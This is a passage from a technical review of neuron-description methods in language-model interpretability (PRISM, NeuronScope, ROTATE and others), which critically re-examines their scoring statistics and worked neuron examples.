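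The minimum group size can also determine whether a rare behaviour is found. CircuitLens needs at least three neighbouring exemplars to start a cluster. Foote's neuron with the 50-to-1 ratio would have about two exemplars of its rare behaviour in a sample of 100, so CircuitLens would discard them as noise. A lower minimum would keep them, but it would also keep many pairs that are similar only by chance.

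*DUNE* shows how much such settings can change the number of groups. Its algorithm, HDBSCAN, determines that number automatically, but the user still chooses how many activations to include and the minimum group size. In one layer of DINOv2, the average was about 4 groups per unit with the 60,000 strongest activations and 8 with 400,000. Lowering the minimum group size from 1,000 to 750 raised the average to 11. The units were the same each time, so none of these averages can be read as the number of meanings a unit has.

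## Grouping by meaning: PRISM in 2025 and NeuronScope in 2026

People who read a neuron's exemplars usually sort them by meaning, and two recent pipelines automate this. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) groups text passages by meaning and writes a description for each group. In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), a language model writes long draft descriptions, and the pipeline then sorts the statements in them. Neither pipeline examines what inside the model triggered the neuron. Both start from a neuron's highest activations, so they search for several meanings on the positive side and leave the negative side undescribed, even in models with gated neurons.

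### Sorting passages by subject

PRISM runs the language model on 512-token passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, and averages the neuron's activation over each passage. It keeps 1,000 passages from the top 1% of these averages, evenly spaced by rank. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means sorts the vectors into five groups. For each group, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 passages with the highest averages, with square brackets around the tokens where the neuron is most active, and writes a short description of what the passages share.

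The even spacing is meant to catch meanings that never produce a neuron's strongest activations. In GPT-2 XL, Kopf and colleagues found that the weakest passages in this range activated neurons at least 15% as strongly as the strongest passages in the early and middle layers they tested, and at least 5% as strongly in the late one. Foote's method discarded everything below 75% of the maximum.

However, because the pipeline averages activations over a passage, it favours weak, widespread activity over a single sharp peak. If a neuron activates at 10 on one token of a 500-token passage and at 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.02. A passage on which it stays at 0.1 throughout has an average of 0.1 and ranks higher. A neuron that responds to one rare word may therefore look as if it responds to a general subject. In a gated neuron, an activation of −10 elsewhere in the passage would cancel the peak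 in the average.

The embedding model also has no information about which tokens activated the neuron, so in the earlier example it would group the recipe with the chef's interview instead of with the other list. Something like this seems to have happened with an SAE feature in GPT-2 Small that Kopf and colleagues present. One of its descriptions is about IBM and cystic fibrosis, another is about a person's name containing "ib", and a third covers financial institutions, people's names and medical scans. IBM and fibrosis have little in common apart from the letters "ib", so the feature probably responds to those letters, much as Llama's neuron 8883 responds to "ab". If so, one sentence would have been enough to describe it, but PRISM's prompt makes such a sentence hard for Gemini to write, because it includes instructions to look for overarching concepts and not to quote words from the passages.

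PRISM's main example, neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, has the same problem. Earlier work had called this neuron "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM gave it varied descriptions, one about quantities and time periods, another about personal experiences or opinions, and a third about indefinite articles in front of various kinds of noun. The group behind the third description had the highest average activation. Phrases such as "a year ago" and "a great time" also contain an indefinite article, so the neuron may simply respond to "a" and "an", though it may really have three meanings. All three descriptions did very well on PRISM's test, but that doesn't settle the question, because texts on any of these subjects are full of indefinite articles.

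Some groups have no common subject. One description from GPT-2 XL lists the health benefits of avocado, gene normalisation, teriyaki chicken wings and parasites in reptiles, among other things. Another reads "Infants, food, and crafting". Five groups may have been too few for these neurons, or their passages may share nothing that an embedding of the whole text would reflect. Other descriptions, such as "Locations of businesses or organizations", would fit much of the text on the web.

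Kopf and colleagues sorted the 300 descriptions from GPT-2 XL into 50 larger groups and had Gemini write headings for them, such as "Commerce/Finance", "Positive Experiences" and "Legal and Administrative Affairs". They treat the result as a map of concepts that the model has learned. As with the BERT neuron whose top sentences changed with the dataset, the groups may reflect the subjects of the texts in C4 as much as what the neurons respond to.

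### Five descriptions against one

To score a description, the pipeline has Gemini write ten texts that match it. It compares the neuron's average activation on each of these texts with its average on each of 1,000 random texts from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written articles and stories. The score is AUROC, the probability that a random matching text has a higher average than a random Cosmopedia text. For example, if two matching texts have averages of 0.5 and 0.2, and four Cosmopedia texts have averages of 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, the matching text has the higher average in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

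This test needs no simulator, so it doesn't depend on how well a language model can predict activations. It also penalizes partial descriptions less. "Dice" can score 1 for the dice and poetry neuron, because the test measures only whether texts about dice activate the neuron, not whether other texts do too.

Kopf and colleagues drew 60 neurons at random from three layers of GPT-2 XL and 60 from three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For comparison they used published single descriptions, including those from Output-Centric, a 2025 method that also considers what a neuron does to the model's output. They also ran PRISM with one group instead of five, and tested what happens when a neuron receives five descriptions that belong to other neurons. The average AUROCs are:

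| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM with one group | 0.75 | not tested |
| Bills and colleagues, one description | 0.64 | none available |
| Choi and colleagues, one description | none available | 0.59 |
| Output-Centric, one description | none available | 0.55 |
| Other neurons' descriptions, best of five | 0.65 | not tested |
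| Other neurons' descriptions, mean of five | 0.52 | not tested |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the top row, where PRISM is far ahead. But the best of five attempts has an advantage over a single attempt even if all the descriptions are equally good. If five scores come from a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For example, descriptions of the wrong neurons score 0.52 on average, close to chance, but the best of five reaches 0.65, slightly more than the single descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for the right neurons.

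Part of this comes from the small number of test texts. For a worthless description, an AUROC based on 10 texts against 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.09 from sampling alone:

√( (10 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.09

The best of five worthless descriptions would therefore score about 0.5 + 1.16 × 0.09, or 0.61. The remaining difference from 0.65 is easy to explain, because ten texts on one subject resemble each other and some subjects will match a neuron by chance.

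We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much of PRISM's lead is due to selection. The gap between 0.52 and 0.65 implies that the scores of the wrong descriptions vary with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the scores of the right ones varied by the same amount around their mean of 0.65, the best of five would reach about 0.78. It actually reached 0.85. Of the 0.20 between PRISM's mean and its best, roughly 0.13 is what we would see with any five descriptions, and the remaining 0.07 means that the right descriptions differ more in quality. (The calculation is rough, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and the five scores aren't independent.)

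Two results hold after this correction. PRISM's descriptions are clearly related to their neurons in GPT-2 XL, because they score higher than the shuffled ones both on average and at their best, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Some of a neuron's five descriptions are also better than others by more than chance would produce. But the claim that five descriptions beat one doesn't hold. The mean score of the five is level with that of the descriptions from 2023 and well below the 0.75 that PRISM achieves with a single group. The comparison with a single group is the fairest in the table, because the explainer, the prompt and the passages are the same.

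Choi and colleagues avoided most of this luck by testing the winning candidate on separate excerpts, but Kopf and colleagues chose the best description using the same ten texts that produced its score. Someone who looked up a neuron in a PRISM database would see all five descriptions without knowing which to trust.

Results for other numbers of groups fit the same explanation. The last column below is the reported mean plus the expected advantage of the best of 3, 5 or 10 attempts, assuming that scores always have a standard deviation of 0.17 around that mean.

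| Groups | Mean score | Best score | Best score expected from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Kopf and colleagues attribute the rising best score to smaller groups isolating finer patterns. That may be partly true, but taking the best of more descriptions would give almost the same numbers even if the spread of scores stayed constant. The falling mean is harder to explain this way. They attribute it to coherent patterns being split across groups, but the explainer also has to describe groups with weaker passages as the number of groups grows, which may also lower the mean.

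The scores also depend heavily on which model writes the test texts. When Kopf and colleagues replaced Gemini with three open models, PRISM's best-of-five score in GPT-2 XL fell to between 0.58 and 0.71. They note that PRISM still outperforms the descriptions from 2023 with every model, which is true of the best-of-five score. With all three replacements, PRISM's mean over the five descriptions was slightly lower than the score of the older single descriptions (0.53 against 0.54, 0.54 against 0.56, and 0.57 against 0.60), though the differences are well within the margin of error.

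In Llama, PRISM's mean score of 0.52 leaves hardly anything to correct, since it is the same as the score for wrong descriptions in GPT-2 XL. Transluce's single descriptions scored 0.59. Only 51% of PRISM's Llama descriptions produced texts with a higher average activation than the random texts, about what chance would give, compared with 63% of Transluce's. Of the two models, only Llama has gated neurons, whose positive and negative activations can cancel when averaged over a passage. Kopf and colleagues don't test whether this explains PRISM's low scores in Llama.

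A high score is not always good evidence that a description is accurate, either. One Llama description, "Locations, events, or entities and their associated details", scored 0.90, although nearly every text mentions a location, an event or an entity. Perhaps the neuron responds to some feature of how Gemini writes when asked for concrete details, and that feature is less common in Cosmopedia's articles and stories.

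On SAE features, one description did at least as well as five. In GPT-2 Small, the best of PRISM's five descriptions tied with Output-Centric at 0.57. For features from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, the best of the five scored 0.54 and the mean was 0.43, while single descriptions scored 0.58 to 0.62. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than SAE features. But averaging over 512 tokens almost erases a feature that activates on only a few, so PRISM may be poorly suited to such features.

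### When descriptions differ

PRISM's second measure, which Kopf and colleagues call the polysemanticity score, is meant to show how varied a neuron's meanings are. An embedding model turns the neuron's five descriptions into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all ten pairs. The name makes the score easy to misread, because a low score indicates a polysemantic neuron and a high score indicates a neuron with a single meaning.

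The measure partly compensates for using a fixed number of groups. One Gemma Scope feature, for example, received five descriptions that nearly all mention units of time in different contexts. The high similarity of these descriptions showed that k-means had split a single meaning into five groups.

But one average can't show how a neuron's meanings are grouped. Suppose three of the five descriptions are about dice and two are about poetry, with a similarity of 0.8 between descriptions of the same topic and 0.3 between descriptions of different topics. Four of the ten pairs share a topic, so the score is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.5. Five loosely related descriptions, each with a similarity of 0.5 to every other, get the same score, even though the first neuron needs two descriptions and the second might need five, or a single better one.

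The score also depends only on the wording of the descriptions, so bad descriptions can make a neuron look polysemantic. In most of the models, a neuron's five descriptions were clearly more alike than five descriptions from different neurons, but in Llama they often weren't. Kopf and colleagues infer that Llama's neurons probably respond to more diverse things. The simpler explanation is that many of these descriptions have little to do with the neuron, as their mean AUROC of 0.52 suggests. If a neuron's top 1,000 passages had been an arbitrary sample of the web, k-means would still have found five groups, Gemini would have described five different subjects, and the score would have been low.

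To compare the measure with human judgement, Kopf and colleagues recruited seven students who were not involved in the project. Each student read the passages for eight features, described each feature's five groups and rated how similar those five descriptions were, from 0 to 1. This took 140 minutes on average. The human ratings largely followed PRISM's scores. A GPT-2 Small feature with a PRISM score of 0.30 got a rating of 0.40, and two Gemma Scope features with high PRISM scores got 0.80 and 0.90.

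Embedding similarity therefore seems to be a decent substitute for asking people whether five descriptions go together, though the evidence comes from only eight features. But the students worked with groups PRISM had already made and tokens it had already marked. If those groups reflect the subjects of web pages more than the distinct patterns the neuron responds to, the students would still have found them diverse.

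Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of groups can't guarantee that the descriptions cover all of a feature's concepts, or even the most important ones. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to earlier methods for image models. Their method chooses the number of groups for each neuron automatically. It doesn't depend on a network's architecture, so they could use it to compare polysemanticity in convolutional networks and transformers. Choosing the number automatically would at least allow a neuron with one meaning to have fewer groups than a neuron with five. PRISM can show that difference only through its similarity score.

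Computing time is another limit. PRISM takes about nine minutes per neuron on one high-end GPU, so describing all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take nearly eight years on that GPU.

### Sorting statements instead of passages

The pipeline in *NeuronScope* uses the same sources of text as Transluce's and marks activating tokens in the same way. GPT-4o reads a neuron's top excerpts and writes drafts that mention every plausible trigger, even triggers that are unlikely to belong together. Given a second prompt, GPT-4o splits the drafts into separate statements, each beginning with "This neuron activates when" or similar words. An embedding model turns the statements into vectors, and HDBSCAN, an algorithm *DUNE* also uses, groups them. The pipeline keeps only the statement nearest the centre of each group.

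GPT-4o then revises each remaining statement over up to five rounds. In each round, it receives earlier versions with their simulation scores and proposes eight new ones. A simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores these, and the best one goes into the next round. In a trial on 20 Llama neurons, the scores had mostly levelled off by the fifth round.

Grouping statements has an advantage over grouping passages. PRISM would probably separate the exemplars of neuron 8883 by subject, whereas drafts that mention the fragment "ab" would end up in one group whatever the subjects of the exemplars. The disadvantage is that the result depends on the drafts. If GPT-4o overlooks a meaning, no later step can recover it, and if it describes one meaning in several unrelated ways, the pipeline counts several meanings. The pipeline also doesn't record which exemplars belong to which description, so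 a reader can't look up the evidence for each one.

*NeuronScope* covers four layers in each of three models. In each layer, the team chose the 200 neurons that were active most often. The ranges across layers are:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
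| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The numbers count groups of statements, so Llama's neurons don't necessarily have twice as many meanings as Gemma's. A group needs only two statements, and longer or more varied drafts produce more groups. The averages for Gemma and Qwen are not far above two, and HDBSCAN by default never returns exactly one group. The paper mentions no change to this setting, so the method may have been unable to identify neurons with only one meaning.

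The choice of neurons also affects *NeuronScope*'s averages. A neuron that is active unusually often probably responds to something general, such as punctuation or common grammatical words, or to many different things. Neither kind is typical, so these averages can't be extended to a whole layer, whereas averages from PRISM's small random sample can. *NeuronScope*'s own counts don't support its suggestion that neurons become more polysemantic in deeper layers. In Llama, the average number of descriptions rises from 5.05 in layer 5 to 5.53 in layer 10, then falls to 4.70 in layer 20 and 4.48 in layer 31.

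### What refinement adds

The abstract of *NeuronScope* reports a significantly higher correlation with activations than "single-pass baselines", but the only baseline with a score is the pipeline itself without its last step, refinement. Refinement rewrites the descriptions using feedback from a simulator but doesn't change the groups, so the baseline also gives each neuron several descriptions, the same number as the full pipeline. The comparison shows that refinement raises the descriptions' scores by between 0.05 and 0.10, but it can't show whether several descriptions are better than one.

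Even the gain is hard to interpret, because some of it could come from picking the highest of many scores. Five rounds of eight candidates make 40 attempts, and the highest of 40 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the rewritten versions were no better than the original on average, and their scores had a standard deviation of just 0.03, picking the highest would still add about 0.065. The two descriptions of Transluce's reinforcement learning neuron differed by more than that. The paper describes a set of held-out texts for scoring the candidates, but no separate set for testing the winner.

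Refinement may also undo the earlier separation of meanings. According to the method section of *NeuronScope*, each description should predict the neuron's activations on the texts that belong to its own meaning. But no step divides the texts by meaning, and an appendix defines the score over one validation set for the whole neuron. A correct description of one meaning then loses points for every text that shows another. For the dice and poetry neuron, GPT-4o could raise the score of "dice" by broadening it to include poetry, and after enough rounds both descriptions might cover both subjects.

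The scores for Llama are no higher than those in Transluce's database, which has one description per side, so they don't show that the newer pipeline is better. They don't show that it is worse either, because the two sets of neurons and texts are different, and scoring partial descriptions on all of a neuron's texts lowers their scores.

### Six descriptions of a neuron for code

An appendix to *NeuronScope* follows neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama from its drafts to its final descriptions. There are six of these, slightly shortened here:

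- code with isolated symbols such as "#", or with nothing or something unusual between double curly braces
- the plus sign, particularly where the version control system Git marks added lines
- the "#" that starts a comment in Python
- code with errors in syntax or logic
- unfinished fragments of code
- the first character of a new line that begins a comment

All six descriptions are about code, so by Gurnee and colleagues' distinction this neuron is at most faceted, like the cutlery neuron. It may not even be faceted, because several of the descriptions overlap heavily. The third and sixth, for example, could easily refer to the same tokens.

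The pipeline marks activating tokens with double curly braces, and in the first description GPT-4o seems to have mistakenly described these markers as part of the text. Braces with nothing between them would appear wherever the activating token was a space or a line break. That would also explain the descriptions of faulty and unfinished code, since stray braces make a program look broken. A single trigger, the beginning of a line with a comment on it, could therefore account for at least four of the six descriptions.

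The drafts also contained one idea that wasn't specific to code. The first draft mentioned calculation, with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and GPT-4o turned it into two separate statements. After the grouping, none of the six final descriptions mentioned calculation. Comments in programs often begin with such words, so this may be the same trigger. If calculation was a second meaning, the pipeline dropped it and described the first meaning six times.

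Refinement mostly made the descriptions longer. For example, "Incomplete code snippets in programming contexts" became "standalone, unfinished programming code fragments that lack complete syntax or contextual closure", which adds no information.

The other two neurons that *NeuronScope* examines closely are similar. Neuron 6025 in layer 5 has three descriptions, about fields that a program accesses, keywords such as "Select", and function names with their parameters. To show that the original drafts had mixed these meanings, the team matched each sentence in the drafts to the most similar description, and found that sentences from the same draft matched different descriptions. This result was almost inevitable, because the descriptions came from those drafts. Neuron 2941 has separate groups of statements about deliberately altered spellings, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs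 of vowels or consonants, though "strange spellings" would cover all three.

A last appendix compares the new pipeline's descriptions of five more Llama neurons with single descriptions written with Transluce's method. Again, no neuron has two plainly unrelated descriptions. For neuron 12085 in layer 5, the single description mentions American towns such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater, often after a reference to a university. The three new descriptions are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions or events, and any town or city in the world. Each of these includes the one before it, so they are three guesses about how general the neuron is. The single description better conveys what the towns have in common.

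One of the new descriptions for neuron 12241 in layer 10 is about the word "combo" when it refers to pairing "rabadon and void staff", two items from the video game League of Legends. This description probably fits one exemplar perfectly but is little help in understanding the neuron. The single description, which mentions words for series and combinations, is more useful. The appendix gives no scores for either set, so *NeuronScope* doesn't show whether three descriptions predict these neurons' activations better than one.

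## Descriptions from the weights, split by sign: ROTATE, April 2026

PRISM and NeuronScope start from text, so their descriptions depend partly on which passages the researchers collected. In April 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues started instead from a neuron's weight vectors, which stay the same whatever text the model reads. Their method, ROTATE (Rotation-Optimized Token Alignment in weighT spacE), breaks each weight vector into directions tied to small sets of related tokens, which they call vocabulary channels. They then combined the channels into two descriptions per neuron, one for each sign, and tested whether splitting by sign helps.

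### Weight vectors as lists of tokens

To predict the next token, a model compares its final state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers can make the same comparison with other vectors inside the model. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did so with what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, which they treated as an update to the model's probabilities for every token. For a single weight vector w, the comparison gives one score per token:

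z = wU

where the columns of U are the token vectors. This is the vector's vocabulary projection. Its highest scores show which tokens an output vector promotes, or which tokens best match what a gate or input vector reads.

Avrahamy and colleagues observed that neurons with a coherent meaning tend to have extreme scores for a few tokens and scores near zero for the rest. Kurtosis measures this pattern:

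kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here μ is the mean of the scores and σ their standard deviation. Subtracting 3 gives a bell curve a kurtosis of 0. If 1 token in 100 has a score of 10 and the others have 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If half the tokens have a score of 10 and the others have 0, the kurtosis is −2.

Kurtosis can also separate two meanings. Suppose the dice and poetry neuron has a vector that gives a score of 10 to dice words and poetry words, each of which makes up 1% of the vocabulary. Its kurtosis is about 45. A direction that keeps only the dice words or only the poetry words has a kurtosis of 95. A search for higher kurtosis will therefore tend to keep one meaning and drop the other.

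Researchers had already linked high kurtosis to single meanings, but they calculated it from text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) measured pre-activations over 100 million tokens and found very high kurtosis in neurons that recur across separately trained models. These neurons are usually off and occasionally very active, as one would expect if each responds to one specific thing. ROTATE instead measures kurtosis across the vocabulary, so it can find its channels without any text.

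Models learn this pattern. In OLMo 2 7B, the median kurtosis of the output vectors was near zero before training, like that of random numbers. It rose sharply early in training and became highest in the middle and final layers.

### Finding one channel at a time

ROTATE looks for a vector v that has high kurtosis but still resembles the original vector w. It minimises

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's scores) + (1 − cosine similarity of v and w)

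The first term rewards kurtosis, the second penalises moving away from w, and λ sets the balance between them. The method doesn't adjust v directly. It learns a vector h that defines a mirror, and v is the reflection of w in that mirror:

v = wR, where R = I − 2hhᵀ / |h|²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With h = (1, −1), for example, the reflection swaps the two entries, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). A reflection never changes a vector's length, and the right h can point w in any direction, so learning h means choosing a direction for w. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues got almost identical results when they combined two reflections into a true rotation.

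After up to 3,000 steps, ROTATE records v as a channel. It then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores by setting those scores to zero in later rounds, and starts again from w. The next search can't gain anything from the masked tokens, so it has to find another set. Without masking, searches tend to find many of the same tokens. When Avrahamy and colleagues ran 20 unmasked searches on each of 50 neurons from different random starts, the top 20 tokens from any two runs overlapped by 60% on average. They also tried subtracting each channel from w before the next round, as similar algorithms commonly do, but this recovered less of the original vector.

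"Glitch tokens" have to be masked from the beginning. They appeared so rarely in training that their vectors have extreme lengths, so a search for extreme scores would otherwise settle on them.

In trials on separate neurons, the value of λ that kept channels closest to the original vector also made them the most alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.46 between pairs. The value that made them most distinct, with an average of 0.13, recovered less of the vector, so Avrahamy and colleagues preferred one in between. They also fixed the number of rounds at 50 instead of estimating how many meanings a neuron has, so the number of channels doesn't measure how polysemantic the neuron is.

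One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has gate-vector channels for riding, platforms and school, and input-vector channels for riding, animals such as donkeys and horses, and the letters "gl". Riding and horses belong together, but platforms and "gl" don't obviously fit with them. A Llama neuron has channels for instructions, loyalty and control on the input side, and for following, orders and submission on the output side. Most of these concern obedience, so this neuron looks faceted rather than polysemantic.

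### Whether the channels belong to the neuron

Fifty channels reconstruct nearly all of a weight vector w, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss pulls every channel towards w. If 50 vectors each had a cosine similarity of 0.4 with w and were otherwise random, their sum would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with w.

A more serious doubt is that ROTATE's search could in principle add a meaning to a vector instead of finding one there. Moving any vector slightly towards the vectors for horse words makes those words stand out, even if the neuron has nothing to do with horses. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the original vector's list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to show that ROTATE finds tokens that an ordinary projection would miss, but random tokens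 would also have a median rank near the middle of the list.

ROTATE produces much the same channels each time, whether it finds them in the weights or adds them itself. Avrahamy and colleagues ran it from four random starts on 50 gate vectors in Gemma and matched the channels between runs. Matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, and their lists of top tokens overlapped by 80%. The channels appeared in a different order in each run, but the set was stable. This rules out luck in the search, though a biased search could also give consistent results.

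Tests of the neuron's behaviour are better evidence. In the faithfulness test, Gemini 2.0 Flash uses a channel's description to write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 unrelated ones. The channel passes if the neuron's peak activations are significantly higher on the first set, at the 5% level. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the channels with the 15 SAE features most similar to each weight vector. In the two layers they studied most closely in each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, 46% to 71% of the channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of the SAE features.

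The random baseline for this test is 20% to 25%, much higher than the 5% expected from the threshold. As in PRISM's test, texts on one subject can match a neuron by chance. If channels with wrong descriptions pass at the baseline rate, only about 30% to 60% of the channels have descriptions that predict the neuron's behaviour.

A simpler method did far worse than ROTATE. It takes the top 50 tokens in the original projection as the first channel, the next 50 as the second, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, only 10% of these channels passed. So ROTATE's search brings the descriptions closer to what the neuron does.

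Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate and input vectors. They assigned each of a vector's 1,000 most activating texts to the channel that matched it best, then measured how much activation remained after removing a channel. Removing the matching channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing another left it nearly unchanged. The drop from removing the matching channel follows partly from the method, since they chose the channel that contributed most for each text. The small effect of removing other channels is stronger evidence that the channels are separate, because removing one that overlapped heavily with the matching channel would also have reduced the activation.

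Output channels need a different test, because an active neuron writes all of them at once. Avrahamy and colleagues replaced a token with the output vector in a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, then counted the tokens it produced. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its own tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, though this increase varied widely between cases.

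### How much is left unexplained

The completeness test measures how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. For each gate vector, Avrahamy and colleagues drew 100 of the 1,000 most activating texts. A language-model judge read each text along with five descriptions and chose the one that best explained the activation. One description was for the channel that best matched the text, and the other four were for channels from other neurons. The judge chose correctly for 49% to 60% of the texts, compared with 36% to 49% for SAE features and 20% for guessing.

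If we correct for guessing, the channels leave at least half of a neuron's top activations unexplained, and nearly two thirds in some layers. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the channels cover most of these activations, but some of the judge's correct choices must be guesses. If the judge recognises the right description for a share k of the texts and guesses among five for the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.2 × (1 − k). An accuracy of 49% then means that k is 36%, and 60% means that k is 50%.

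The judge was right less often in other layers, for 36% of the texts in layer 8 of Llama and 37% in layer 24 of Gemma. By the same calculation, that leaves about four fifths unexplained. Avrahamy and colleagues chose their main layers because the weights there align well with the vocabulary.

These figures cover only the texts that activate the gate vector most, so weaker activations may be even harder to explain. On the other hand, some failures may come from a poor description of a good channel. The judge never had to choose between two channels of the same neuron, which would be harder than rejecting descriptions from unrelated neurons.

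Part of the gap arises because ROTATE can find only meanings that a set of tokens expresses. As examples of what it can't find, Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that track position in the text or adjust how confident the model is. The Gemma 3 neuron that measures distance from the last line break would be another, since no set of tokens expresses a distance.

### Neuron 9005

Avrahamy and colleagues' most detailed example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Its most positive activations are on technical text about signs and comparisons, such as computer code with minus signs and a remark that x − y gives the same result as x + (−y). Its most negative ones are on phrases about time and delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817" and "for many years". The channels that explain each side are:

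| | Positive side | Negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation shown | 2.76 | −4.53 |
| Gate channel | "negative", "Negative" | "until", "Until" |
| Input channel | "negative", "positive" | "until", "Until" |
| Input product | 1.76 | −2.25 |
| Output tokens promoted | "negative", "positive", closing brackets, dashes | "wasn't", "didn't", "until", "wait" |

The gate vector responds to both text about signs and text about delay, so the neuron can activate on either. The input vector determines the activation's sign. It points towards the tokens "negative" and "positive" and away from "until", so its product with the state is positive for text about signs and negative for text about delay.

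The output vector has the same two sides. Its projection gives high scores to "negative" and "positive" and very low scores to "until", "wait" and "wasn't", so a positive activation promotes the first group and a negative activation promotes the second. The tokens for "until" include the Spanish "hasta" and the beginning of the French "jusqu'à", so this part of the neuron responds to the meaning in several languages.

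Neuron 9005 behaves like Gerstner and Schütze's idealised "review" neuron on both sides. When the state leans towards "until", the neuron pushes it further that way, and it does the same for "negative" and "positive". Avrahamy and colleagues describe these as two coherent but distinct functions. The two may be loosely related, since "wasn't" is a grammatical negation and the other side concerns the word "negative". But "for many years" has nothing to do with negation, and a single description that covered everything would have to be very vague.

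Transluce's pipeline could have found both sides of this neuron from exemplars, but the channels also help explain how one neuron can have both. The explanation is still only qualitative. Avrahamy and colleagues give gate values of 2.16 and 4.41 for the two channels. Multiplying these by the input products gives 3.80 and −9.92, which have the right signs but are far from the actual values of 2.76 and −4.53.

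Splitting by sign also doesn't fully describe this neuron. Its gate vector has another channel for tokens used in programming graphical interfaces, which fits neither "positive and negative" nor "until".

### From channels to two descriptions

ROTATE finds the channels without text, but uses text examples to describe them. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes a short description of each of the first 25 gate channels and the first 25 input channels, based on the channel's top 50 tokens and up to five strongly activating examples. Covering all of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 23 million descriptions, as many as Choi and colleagues generated as candidates for their database.

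ROTATE then sorts the input channels by skewness, which measures whether the extreme scores are mostly high or mostly low:

skewness = average of ((z − μ) / σ)³

An input channel with positive skewness points towards its tokens, so text that matches them should produce a positive activation. A channel with negative skewness, like the "until" channel of neuron 9005, points away from its tokens, so text that matches them should produce a negative activation. These signs assume a positive gate. Gemini writes the positive description from the positively skewed input channels and the negative description from the negatively skewed ones, using all the gate channels for both. Each description can have up to 50 words.

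ROTATE only partly separates the two sides, because both descriptions use all the gate channels. Neuron 9005's "until" gate channel belongs to its negative side, but Gemini also receives that channel's description when generating the neuron's positive description. Each neuron description also condenses more than 25 channel descriptions into 50 words, so most channels get a word or two at most. As with CircuitLens, merging discards much of the detail the method found.

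To test whether splitting helps, Avrahamy and colleagues compared it with a version that gave Gemini all the gate and input channels at once. They took 20 random Llama neurons and up to 50 texts for each sign of each neuron. A judge read one text and two descriptions and chose the better one. It did this twice with the order reversed, and a description won only if the judge chose it both times. They ran a similar contest between versions of an exemplar-based baseline. The win rates, which compare only versions of the same method, were:

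| Method | Version | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | split by sign | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| ROTATE | combined | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| ROTATE | combined, only positively skewed gate channels | 31.7% | not tested |
| Exemplars | combined, exemplars only | 57.5% | 61.8% |
| Exemplars | split by sign, with vocabulary tokens | 67.5% | 47.1% |
| Exemplars | as above, but with the tokens described first | 25.0% | 40.6% |

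For ROTATE, the split version did better on both signs, by a wide margin on positive texts. Its lead on negative texts is less certain. If all the texts for one neuron tend to favour the same version, the test has only 20 independent results, and a lead of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 21. The standard error is smaller if verdicts vary between texts for the same neuron, but 20 neurons are still too few to establish which version is better on negative texts.

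The split version probably also had the advantage of more words per sign. If the combined version was limited to 50 words too, it had to cover both signs in that space, and the judge compared it with a description that spent all 50 words on the sign in question. A combined description of 100 words might have done as well.

In the exemplar-based baseline, splitting did better on positive texts but worse on negative ones, where it scored 47.1% against 61.8% for the combined version. This is the opposite of ROTATE's result, but the two baseline versions also gave Gemini different inputs. The combined version used only 20 exemplars, whereas the split version added the top tokens from the gate and input vectors. Those tokens may have distracted Gemini, in which case the result isn't evidence against splitting. Avrahamy and colleagues still used the split version for both signs in their main comparison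 because it had the most information.

### Against Transluce's descriptions

For the main comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues drew 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared ROTATE's descriptions with those from Transluce's database and from the exemplar-based baseline. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

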